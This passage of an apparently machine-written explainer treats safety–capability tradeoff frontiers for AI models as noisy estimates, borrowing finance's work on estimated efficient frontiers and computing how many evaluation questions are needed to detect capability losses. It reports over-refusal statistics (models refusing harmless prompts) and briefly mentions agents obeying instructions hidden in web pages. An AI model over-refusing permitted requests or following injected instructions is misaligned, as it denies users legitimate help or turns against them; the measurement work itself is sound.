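# Estimating Safety–Capability Tradeoff Frontiers from Noisy Evaluation Data

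## What a safety–capability frontier is

A safety–capability frontier is the outer edge of a plot of AI models, with a measure of how safely each model behaves on one axis and a measure of how much it can do on the other. The models on the edge are those that no other model in the plot beats on both measures. Researchers draw these plots to find out how much capability models lose when they are made safer. If the safest models on the edge are also the least capable, the slope of the edge appears to show how much capability is given up for each point of safety gained. Economists call this kind of edge a Pareto frontier, and investors have long used a similar curve, the efficient frontier, which plots return against risk.

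Each point shows the safety and capability scores of one *configuration*, which is either a model or one version of a model produced by a particular training recipe or setting. For example, a developer might train one model five times, with a different amount of safety data each time, and plot all five versions.

Every point is an estimate, because a test has a limited number of questions and graders make mistakes. The frontier consists of the points that scored well, some of them by luck.

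### What the axes measure

An evaluation is a set of questions or tasks, plus a rule for scoring what a model does with them. For a mathematics test, the rule can simply compare the model's answer with the correct one. Most safety tests need a judge, either a person or another language model, to read each response and decide whether it is harmful.

The basic safety measure is the harmful score, the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. A useless model can get a perfect score. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues noted in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but of no use. So researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had judge models sort each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.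 Their over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and their harmful score is the share of toxic prompts that get an unsafe response. For agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line), researchers usually count risky actions instead. These include deleting files the agent was told to keep, or obeying an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page.

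Capability measures are just as varied, and include accuracy on exam-style questions, the share of tasks an agent completes, and helpfulness in conversation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports accuracy on tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, and separately how often a model complies with harmless requests. Unhelpful answers still counted as successes if they complied, so the compliance rate measures willingness more than usefulness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to the models and either pick the more helpful of two responses, or try to provoke bad behavior and pick the more harmful one. The researchers also used crowdworkers' preferences to compute Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Only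 the differences between these ratings are meaningful.

The choice of capability measure can determine whether a tradeoff appears. If a developer makes a model refuse requests of all kinds more often, the model scores better on harmful requests. Its accuracy on a mathematics test may not change, because mathematics questions give it little to refuse, and the plot then shows a safety gain with no loss of capability. If the capability axis instead measures compliance with harmless requests, the same change appears as a loss.

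### Dominance and the three frontiers

Here are five configurations with invented scores, in percent. Safety is 100 minus the harmful score, so higher is better on both axes.

| Configuration | True safety | True capability | Measured safety | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 94 | 61 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 88 | 67 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 81 | 74 |
| D | 85 | 68 | 89 | 72 |
| E | 70 | 74 | 72 | 78 |

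A configuration is *dominated* if another is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. On the true scores, B dominates D because it is both safer (90 against 85) and more capable (70 against 68), and C dominates E. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so those three make up the frontier.

In practice nobody has the true scores. Write $s_i$ and $c_i$ for the true safety and capability of configuration $i$, the scores it would get with an endless supply of similar questions and a judge that never erred. Write $\hat{s}_i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ for the measured scores, which are the true ones plus some error. Let $F$ be the set of configurations that are non-dominated on true scores, and $\hat{F}$ the set that are non-dominated on measured scores. There are then three frontiers to keep apart:

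- The *true frontier* is the set of points $(s_i, c_i)$ for $i$ in $F$.
- The *estimated frontier* is the set of points $(\hat{s}_i, \hat{c}_i)$ for $i$ in $\hat{F}$.
- The *actual frontier* is the set of points $(s_i, c_i)$ for $i$ in $\hat{F}$. It holds the true scores of the configurations that looked best.

For the five configurations they come out like this, with safety first in each pair:

| Frontier | Points |
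|---|---|
| True | A (95, 60), B (90, 70), C (80, 75) |
| Estimated | A (94, 61), D (89, 72), C (81, 74), E (72, 78) |
| Actual | A (95, 60), D (85, 68), C (80, 75), E (70, 74) |

Chance raised D's scores on both tests and lowered B's, so D has taken B's place on the estimated frontier. Anyone who picks D expects 89 and 72 but gets 85 and 68. The error is worse for E. On the estimated frontier, moving from C to E lowers safety by 9 points and raises capability by 4, which some developers would accept. The move actually lowers safety by 10 points and capability by 1. Errors of this size are ordinary, since on a test with 200 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 70% by about 3 points.

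The three names come from Broadie's *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters* (1993), which defined them for investment portfolios and pointed out that only the estimated frontier is observable. In his simulations, the estimated frontier tended to overstate how well the chosen portfolios performed.

If two configurations on the estimated frontier differ in measured safety, the safer one must have lower measured capability, or it would dominate the other. So an estimated frontier with more than one distinct point always slopes downward, even if the scores are completely random. The true frontier slopes downward in true scores for the same reason. The actual frontier may not, because noise in the measured scores affects which configurations are on it. In the example, C is both safer and more capable than E.

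A very small difference in scores can keep a model on the frontier. Al Hasan and Biswas list five models tested on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look unsafe but mostly are not. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and had a harmful score of 0.16%, so it dominates Llama-3-8B, which scored 11.12% and 0.30%. Qwen does not dominate Falcon-3-7B, at 9.47% and 0.00%, only because Falcon's harmful score is 0.16 points lower, a difference of fewer than two harmful answers per thousand. Going from Qwen to Falcon therefore removes those few harmful answers but adds almost nine points of over-refusal. If the judge had decided a couple of answers differently, this tradeoff might disappear.

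### Three claims from one plot

People use plots like these to support three different claims: that safer models tend to be less capable among those that exist, that one intervention makes one model less capable, and that no method could achieve a better combination of safety and capability.

To show that existing models line up, a researcher needs many models scored on the same tests. The pattern must appear across the whole cloud of points, because the cloud's edge slopes downward whether or not the models line up. The current evidence for such a pattern is weak. Across 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful score, where a tradeoff would give a clearly negative number. They conclude that a model's refusal rate essentially does not predict its vulnerability, but 21 models are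 too few to support that conclusion. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, which rules out a tight tradeoff but not a moderate one.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in people's everyday lives, found that safety stayed roughly flat as capability rose across 15 recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score but was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

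A claim about one intervention on one model is narrower and easier to test. The capability that a given model loses when a developer trains it to be safer is its *safety tax*, which many papers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests $D_{\text{eval}}$, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. A negative value means that the training helped. The evidence has to come from the same model, on the same tests with the same settings, before and after, with enough questions to tell a loss from chance. Ideally there is also a control: the same model after an equal amount of training on harmless data that has nothing to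 do with safety. Without one, the formula charges safety for whatever damage any extra training would have done.

The claim that no method could do better is far stronger, and a plot can't establish it because it contains only the methods that somebody tried. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) draws a separate frontier for each of two training methods applied to a Qwen model. One method imitates example answers, the other learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the two frontiers cover different regions of the plot. A new method can also move the frontier. In 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues plotted harmlessness against helpfulness for models trained on human feedback and saw a tradeoff. Models trained with their new method, in which an AI system judged harmlessness against a short list of written principles, were less harmful at the same level of helpfulness, so the older models' frontier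 was not a limit. Some of that gain may come from the grading, since the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, and the new method was meant to make responses less evasive.

Showing that no method could do better would require a theoretical argument for why safety and capability must conflict, or at least a long record of varied, serious attempts that all reached the same limit. Writers can easily make the claim without either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, but its evidence covers only methods tried so far. It cites a handful of experiments, including a 2025 study that trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and mitigations that still left a slight loss.

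### The early history of the alignment tax

Researchers discussed this tradeoff as an "alignment tax" before they plotted it as a frontier. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first measurements on language models were mixed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put a long prompt of polite, helpful example conversations in front of models of various sizes. Small models got worse at writing Python code, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changes in question formatting had a much larger effect. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with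 human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on human ratings to make InstructGPT, and its scores fell on reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reduced the losses and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation still lagged. InstructGPT had no training specifically for harmlessness, so these losses came mostly from training it to follow instructions. A month later Bai, Jones and colleagues, who did train for harmlessness, reported severe alignment taxes on small models and "alignment bonuses" on their two largest, which did better on questions posed without worked examples and no worse on questions posed with them. They warned that studies of small models alone could mislead. All these results come from models several generations old, so we can't use them to infer the size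 of the tradeoff in today's models.

### Why the curve matters

The size of the tax affects whether developers use a safety method. Ouyang and colleagues argued that people might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that a tax gives them a reason to prefer more capable but less aligned models. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page describes two responses that Christiano distinguished: getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, and reducing it through research. A steep frontier makes coordination look urgent, because a developer who accepts the tax alone falls behind, while a flat one suggests that developers could simply adopt the safer configuration. If the estimated slope is partly noise, developers may choose the wrong response.

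Regulators have a similar problem, with less access to the data. Ulurmak and Kurban (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026) note that the EU AI Act and guidance from the US standards agency NIST create a need for evaluation evidence that outsiders can interpret. But they found no single protocol that covers the several dimensions of safety and that testers apply consistently across leading models. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A rule based on scores without uncertainty estimates can easily reward the wrong configuration. In the invented example, a regulator that required a measured safety score of at least 89 would accept D, whose true score is 85, and reject B, whose true score is 90.

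## Finance's experience with estimated efficient frontiers

### Markowitz's problem

The efficient frontier comes from the economist Harry Markowitz, who asked in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) how investors should divide their money among securities whose future returns are uncertain. He proposed that investors treat expected return as good and variance as bad. He rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone because it never favors diversification, since investors would put everything into the one security with the highest expected return. Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the return.

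Suppose there are $N$ securities, and an investor puts a share $x_i$ of the money into security $i$, which has expected return $\mu_i$. Write $\sigma_{ij}$ for the covariance of securities $i$ and $j$, which measures how far their returns rise and fall together. The portfolio then has expected return and variance

$$\mu_P = \sum_i x_i \mu_i, \qquad \sigma_P^2 = \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j \sigma_{ij}.$$

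The investor's problem, in the form that Broadie used, is to choose the shares that maximize

$$\mu_P - t\,\sigma_P^2,$$

with no negative shares and a total of 1. The number $t$ expresses how much the investor dislikes risk. At $t = 0$ only return matters, and at very large $t$ only variance does. Solving the problem for every $t$ in between traces out the efficient frontier.

The calculation needs an expected return and a standard deviation for each security, and a correlation for each pair. That makes 20 numbers for five securities and 1,325 for fifty, and nobody knows any of them. Markowitz divided the work into two stages, forming beliefs about future returns and then choosing a portfolio, and said that his paper covered only the second. For the first, he suggested adjusting past averages by judgment and expected that someone would find better methods. *Mean–variance portfolio optimization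 when means and covariances are unknown* (Lai, Xing and Chen, 2011) reports that when people put past estimates straight into a theory that assumes the true values, the resulting portfolios could perform poorly and had weights that made little sense.

### Broadie's simulations

With real securities, nobody can check an estimated frontier against the true one. Broadie therefore made up five securities, with true values typical of monthly stock returns and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. He drew 24 months of random returns from them and estimated everything from those 24 months, as an investor would. All figures are percent per month:

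| Security | True mean | Estimated mean | True standard deviation | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

The estimated standard deviations were roughly right, but the estimated means were not. Security 3 has a true mean of 1.4% and an estimated mean of 4.2%. An error that large is unlucky but not extraordinary, because the standard error of a 24-month average for this security is $9.5/\sqrt{24}$, or about 1.9 points. That is more than the whole 1.6-point range of the true means.

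The portfolio with the highest return on the estimated frontier was invested entirely in security 3. An investor who bought it would have expected 4.2% a month but earned 1.4% on average, while security 5 offered 2.2%. That 1.4% was the lowest true return on the actual frontier. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance, by contrast, was close to the true minimum-variance portfolio.

Broadie then repeated the exercise 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes. For a given $t$, he compared the true return of the portfolio the investor would have chosen with that of the truly best portfolio. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps (the square root of the average squared gap) in percent per month.

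| Investor's $t$ | Return of the best portfolio | Error, 24 months | Error, 120 months | Error, 360 months | Error, 600 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (lowest variance) | 1.26 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0 (highest return) | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Returns on the true frontier range only from 1.26% to 2.20%, so with two years of data the error in return at $t = 3$ is about 40% of that range. The error in risk is also large, as the chosen portfolio's true standard deviation typically differed from the best portfolio's 6.49% by 1.27 points. More data helps most at the low-variance end, where 25 times as many months cut the error in return by almost a factor of five, in line with the square-root rule. At the high-return end, the same increase cut the error only to about a third.

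Collecting more data helps only up to a point, because the behavior of securities changes over time. Broadie tested monthly returns on five classes of US assets from 1926 to 1988 and found strong evidence that their behavior had shifted within any window longer than 360 months. An investor with $t = 1$ needs about that many months of data to bring the typical error in return below 0.2 points a month, so the oldest returns in a large enough sample may describe a different market.

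### Why the high-return end is less reliable

Average returns are hard to estimate. Take two securities with true average returns of 1.5% and 1.0% a month. One is half as good again as the other, which over years would make a great difference to an investor. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 7% and their correlation is 0.5. The monthly difference between them then also has a standard deviation of 7%. For the better security to have the higher sample average with 90% probability, the number of months $n$ must satisfy

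$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.28 \times 7}{1.5 - 1.0}\right)^2 \approx 321,$$

where 1.28 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 90%. That is almost 27 years. If the correlation is only 0.1, so that less of the noise cancels when the investor compares the two, it takes about 50 years. Telling apart two standard deviations of 7% and 6% with the same confidence takes less than five years.

An investor at the low-variance end needs only the standard deviations and correlations, while one at the high-return end needs only the average returns. Broadie also checked which inputs are most worth improving. With 48 months of data and $t = 3$, the typical error in the portfolio's return was 0.31 points a month. Halving the errors in the average returns reduced it to 0.21, but halving those in the standard deviations or in the correlations reduced it only to 0.30.

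The two ends also differ in how many securities they hold. The portfolio with the highest expected return holds a single security, so it carries that security's full estimation error. The portfolio with the lowest variance usually holds many, and their errors partly cancel. Broadie gives an example of two securities that both truly return 1% a month but have estimates of 1.4% and 0.4%. An investor who splits the money equally expects 0.9%, which is 0.1 percentage points too low, while one who picks the higher estimate expects 1.4%, which is 0.4 points too high.

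### How the overstatement grows, and a correction

Those errors measure how far investors fall short of the best they could have done. Investors also need to know how far the estimated frontier overstates what they will get. Broadie measured this gap with 48 months of data, assuming in the investor's favor that some unspecified method had already moved each estimated average return halfway to its true value. To add securities, he made copies of the original five with the same means and standard deviations.

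| Number of securities | Overstatement of return at $t = 1$, points per year | Understatement of standard deviation at the low-variance end, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 1.50 |

Each doubling of the number of securities added about two points a year to the overstatement, because a longer list is more likely to contain a security with a very lucky record. An overstatement of 10.6 points is about 40% of the best security's annual return of 26.4%. The right-hand column shows that at the low-variance end, the estimated return is right on average, but the risk is understated, and the understatement grows with the number of securities.

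As investors consider more securities, the estimated frontier improves faster than the actual one, so the estimated frontier overstates the benefit of a wider choice.

Broadie proposed correcting the bias by simulation. The investor doesn't know the true values, but can use the estimates in their place:

1. Treat the estimated means, standard deviations and correlations as if they were true.
2. Draw artificial data from them, as many months as the real sample has, and compute an estimated frontier from the artificial data.
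3. Compute how the portfolios on that frontier would really perform under the values assumed in step 1.
4. Repeat many times, average the gap for each $t$, and take it off the original estimated frontier.

The adjustment can be large. With five securities, 48 months and $t = 1$, Broadie's figures lower the apparent annual return from 25.0% to 20.3% and raise the apparent standard deviation from 24.2% to 25.1%. When he tried the full procedure on one simulated dataset, the corrected frontier was a better guide to performance than the uncorrected one, though not exact.

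The correction is probably too small in most cases, because estimated means are more spread out than true ones. In the 24-month example, the estimated means run from −0.9% to 4.2%, while the true means run from 0.6% to 2.2%. The best security therefore stands out more clearly in the artificial data than it does in reality, and investors pick the wrong one less often. The procedure also doesn't change the choice of portfolio, so an investor who bought security 3 would still own it, though with a more realistic idea of its return.

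### When assets are many relative to the data

The bias in risk has a simple formula. *Second Order Risk* (Shepard, 2009) starts with two assets that both have a true standard deviation of 10%. A manager looks at ten periods of returns and buys whichever asset has varied less. On average, he forecasts a risk of 8.7% instead of the true 10%. An investor who always holds the first asset also makes errors, but they are unbiased. Two people can therefore hold the same asset, look at the same data and still have reason to forecast different risks, because one of them used the data to choose the asset.

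With more assets, the manager can combine them so that their past ups and downs cancel. Some of that cancellation is real and some is coincidence, and the calculation makes full use of both. If there are as many assets as observations, there is always some combination whose past returns did not vary at all. For $N$ assets and $T$ observations, with short sales allowed (selling borrowed securities, which amounts to holding a negative share), Shepard derived

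$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{forecast variance} \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{T}\right)^{-2}.$$

With 50 assets and 100 observations, $N/T$ is 0.5 and the factor is $0.5^{-2} = 4$, so the true variance is four times the forecast. The true standard deviation is therefore twice the forecast, which Shepard also found when he simulated this case. With 90 assets and the same 100 observations, the formula gives a true standard deviation ten times the forecast.

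That factor combines two errors, because the estimated frontier understates the lowest achievable variance and the portfolio chosen from it has a true variance above that minimum. Bodnar, Hautsch and colleagues (2024) proved in *Consistent Estimation of the High-Dimensional Efficient Frontier* that when the number of assets $N$ and the number of observations $T$ are both large, the lowest variance on the estimated frontier is about $1 - N/T$ times the lowest variance on the true one. Suppose an investor with perfect knowledge could get the standard deviation down to 10%, a variance of 100. With $N/T = 0.5$, the estimated frontier shows a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of 7.1%. By Shepard's formula, the portfolio's true variance is four times that, 200, or a standard deviation of 14.1%.

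Bodnar and colleagues also found that the slope is wrong. They write the frontier as

$$(R - R_0)^2 = s\,(V - V_0),$$

where $R$ and $V$ are return and variance, $R_0$ and $V_0$ are their values for the lowest-variance portfolio, and $s$ determines how much extra return an investor gets for accepting extra variance. Under their main conditions, the estimated $s$ is too large by a factor of $1/(1 - N/T)$. With $N/T = 0.5$ it is twice the true value, so the estimated frontier shows about 41% too much extra return for any given amount of extra variance. Taking risk looks better rewarded than it is.

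Both biases depend only on $N$ and $T$, which the investor knows, so both are easy to correct. Bodnar and colleagues' correction recovers the true frontier, which an investor with imperfect estimates can't reach, while Shepard's estimates how the chosen portfolio will behave, which is usually what the investor needs to know. Shepard tested his correction on ten years of daily US stock returns, with portfolios of 10 to 100 stocks and between 1.5 and 4 observations per stock. The ordinary forecasts were too low in every case, and the corrected ones were nearly as accurate as forecasts for portfolios chosen at random from the same stocks. Because the random portfolios had no such bias, Shepard could attribute it to the optimization rather than to some peculiarity of stock returns.

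### "Error maximization" and the test against equal weighting

Investment managers had been slow to adopt Markowitz's method, and Michaud (1989) argued in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* that many of them had good reason. His main criticism, now known as "error maximization", was that the method tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints on the weights, it could do worse than dividing the money equally among the available securities. He still thought it better than many improvised methods, and more useful with carefully adjusted inputs and sensible constraints.

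The phrase is slightly too strong, since the method maximizes estimated performance and picks up errors only because the estimates contain them. The comparison with equal weighting is the more useful part of the criticism because anyone can test it. Equal weighting has no estimation error because it uses no estimates, but it also ignores all the information in the data. If optimization can't beat equal weighting, the errors in the estimates outweigh the benefit of using the data.

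In the best-known test, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 portfolio models with equal weighting on seven sets of real returns. None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting, although several were designed to cope with estimation error, some by pulling the estimates toward a common value. Each model chose its weights from a window of past months, and the researchers judged how the portfolio did afterwards, mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation.

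*1/N*, the 2006 draft of the paper, gives monthly Sharpe ratios for each dataset. These are three of them, with Markowitz's method in its plain form:

| Dataset | Optimized, on the data used to choose it | Optimized, on later data | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by company size and book value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

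The first column comes from an estimated frontier, and the second is an attempt to measure the actual one. The draft describes the first column as performance without estimation error, but the column overstates that performance. Weights chosen to fit a particular set of returns perform better on those returns than the best weights would on new ones, so even an investor with perfect knowledge should expect less than 0.385 from the US sectors. Equal weighting therefore loses less performance than it appears to in the table.

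Plain optimization did badly because it produced absurd weights. The draft illustrates this with two assets that each have a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The sensible choice is to put half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, one percentage point too high, the method puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. With the real data the weights were far worse, reaching millions of percent on one dataset.

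DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data plain optimization would need before it was expected to beat equal weighting. For values typical of the US stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually have 5 or 10 years of data. Optimization did better with few assets, and in the draft's three-asset dataset several of the models beat equal weighting, though not by a statistically significant margin. Models that barred short sales, or that ignored average returns and only minimized variance, also performed much closer to equal weighting. A few beat it significantly, but only on the datasets of stocks grouped by size and book value. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison fifteen years later in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

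### The defense of optimization

The investment researcher Mark Kritzman has defended optimization since his 2006 paper *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* He makes the argument again in *Error Maximization*, a chapter of *A Practitioner's Guide to Asset Allocation*, which he wrote with William Kinlaw and David Turkington. They accept that optimization puts too much money into assets whose returns the investor has overestimated, that the resulting forecasts are wrong, and that adding assets usually makes the problem worse. But they argue that this does little harm. If two assets are very similar, a small error can move a lot of money from one to the other, but this barely changes how the portfolio behaves. If the assets are very different, a small error should not move much money.

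This is partly right, but whether unstable weights matter depends heavily on the constraints, as the example of the two identical assets shows. If short sales are forbidden, the investor who overestimates the first asset puts 100% into it. The true return is still 8% and the standard deviation is still 20%, almost exactly what the correct portfolio would have given. The weights are completely wrong, but the only loss is the extra percentage point of return the investor expected. If short sales are allowed, the investor chooses weights of 635% and −535% and estimates an expected return of 14.4%. The true return is again 8%, but the standard deviation is now about 26%.

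Broadie's simulations, which did not allow short sales, also give the defense some support. With enough data, many of the chosen portfolios were close to the true frontier but far from the point on it that the investor intended. Around the middle of the frontier, an investor is nearly indifferent between neighboring points, so a small error in the inputs moves the choice a long way but leaves the investor only slightly worse off.

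The argument is also weaker than it looks because it is about small errors. For their test in *Asset Allocation*, Kinlaw, Kritzman and Turkington (2017) raised the expected returns of two assets by one percentage point and lowered that of a third by one point. But sampling errors are usually bigger than that. For a stock index with a standard deviation of 16% a year, the standard error of the average annual return is about 5 points after ten years of data and still 2.5 points after forty.

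Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's 2006 paper, tried the more realistic version. He took Kritzman's own example of eight countries' stock indexes with nearly identical expected returns, which should suit the defense perfectly. He treated Kritzman's inputs as the truth, drew 60 months of returns from them, optimized on those, and scored the resulting portfolio with the true inputs. The scores below are expected return minus a penalty for variance, for three levels of dislike of risk:

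| Dislike of risk | Best possible portfolio | Equal weighting | Optimized from 60 months, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

Equal weighting did better than optimization every time. In the top row, it fell 0.1 short of the best possible portfolio, while optimization fell 1.2 short. Kritzman was right that the choice among similar assets matters little, but that is also why equal weighting does so well there, since optimization has little to gain and can still lose. In Kritzman's other example, which uses four indexes that differ widely, the two methods performed about equally well. Michaud's company sells a patented alternative that averages the portfolios from many simulated frontiers, so he has a commercial interest in the question. But his result agrees with Broadie's and with that of DeMiguel and colleagues, who had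 no such product to sell.

A second defense of optimization attributes its poor results to the inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that equal weighting looks good only because its supporters estimate expected returns from short rolling windows of past data, which often produce implausible figures. They found that optimized portfolios outperformed equally weighted ones on later data when expected returns came from longer histories, or even from simple, plausible assumptions. Michaud's simulation doesn't rebut this, because it used the kind of short sample they object to. Their result is also consistent with Broadie's, since he had already warned against using past average returns and advised investors to take expected returns from a model instead.

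Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Comment*, used simulations to examine how good forecasts must be for optimization to beat equal weighting. They measured skill by the correlation between forecasts and later returns. With between 5 and 500 stocks, equal weighting still beat optimization at a correlation of 0.1 when short sales were allowed. At 0.3 or higher, optimization could do better. They also cite a 1988 simulation with 200 stocks, in which banning short sales and limiting individual holdings could improve the optimized portfolios relative to equal weighting.

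These simulations settle the dispute for investors who have only a few years of past returns. Unconstrained optimization will usually do worse for them than equal weighting, and any optimized portfolio will look better in advance than it turns out to be. Kritzman and his co-authors accept the second point and mostly avoid the first by assuming better inputs. A simulation can't show whether real investors have such inputs, because whoever runs it decides how good the forecasts are.

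## How noisy AI evaluation scores are, and how they differ from investment returns

Investors choose badly because average returns are noisy. An evaluation score is also an average, with at least five sources of error: the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers, randomness in its training, the wording of the prompts, and mistakes by the judge. Adding questions reduces some of these errors but not others.

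### The choice of questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes between using a score to estimate how well a model does on the questions in the test and using it to estimate how well the model would do on the whole population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider margin of error, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. It is usually the one that matters for a frontier, since developers want to know how a model will behave on requests that aren't in the test.

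The usual starting point for calculating this error is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply. Suppose a model has a true score $p$ and answers each of $n$ independent questions once, either rightly or wrongly. The standard error of its measured score is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a true score of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 200 questions, 1.3 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 5,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured score.

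The formula fails when questions come in groups, because a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test, and almost doubled on MGSM, which repeats its mathematics problems in several languages. With $m$ questions per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

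Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked that formula on GSM-Symbolic, a test that turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each. The correlation was about 0.74, so the formula predicts that a score on ten variants of each of ten templates has $1 + 9 \times 0.74 = 7.7$ times the variance of a score on 100 unrelated questions. Those 100 variants are then worth only about 13 unrelated questions. The measured standard deviation was 9.2 points, against 2.7 for 100 questions from 100 templates. This gap is even larger than the formula predicts, mainly because 100 templates are a large part of the whole pool, so their average varies unusually little. Grouping mattered much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, where concentrating 40 tasks in two repositories raised the standard deviation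 from 7.1 to 9.0. A safety test that wraps a hundred requests in the same few jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) could easily resemble GSM-Symbolic in this respect.

### Detecting a small loss of capability

To measure a safety tax, a researcher needs the standard error of a difference between two scores. If models A and B answer the same questions, it is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

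where $r$ is the correlation between their results on individual questions. If they answer different questions, $r$ is zero. Pairing helps because the luck of the draw affects both models alike. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the difference roughly where it was.

Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%. A researcher wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If the variance per question is about $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for both versions, the number of questions needed is

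$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.16 \times (1 - r)}{0.02^2}.$$

| Correlation between per-question results | Questions needed per model |
|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 6,300 |
| 0.5 | 3,100 |
| 0.7 | 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 630 |

Using the slightly larger variance of a 78% score for the second version raises the unpaired figure to about 6,500 and the figure for 0.7 to about 1,950.

A correlation of 0.7 is probably optimistic if each model answers each question once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. The standard error of the difference was usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. At that correlation, with scores near 80% on 500 tasks (the size of SWE-bench Verified), the smallest loss a researcher could reliably detect would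 be about 5 points. Many reports of "no significant loss" would be compatible with a real loss of several points. Wang's data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so the typical correlation on safety tests may be different.

A reader can use pairing only if the researchers publish results for individual questions. If a paper gives just two percentages, the reader has to guess $r$ or use the unpaired formula.

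### Randomness in the answers

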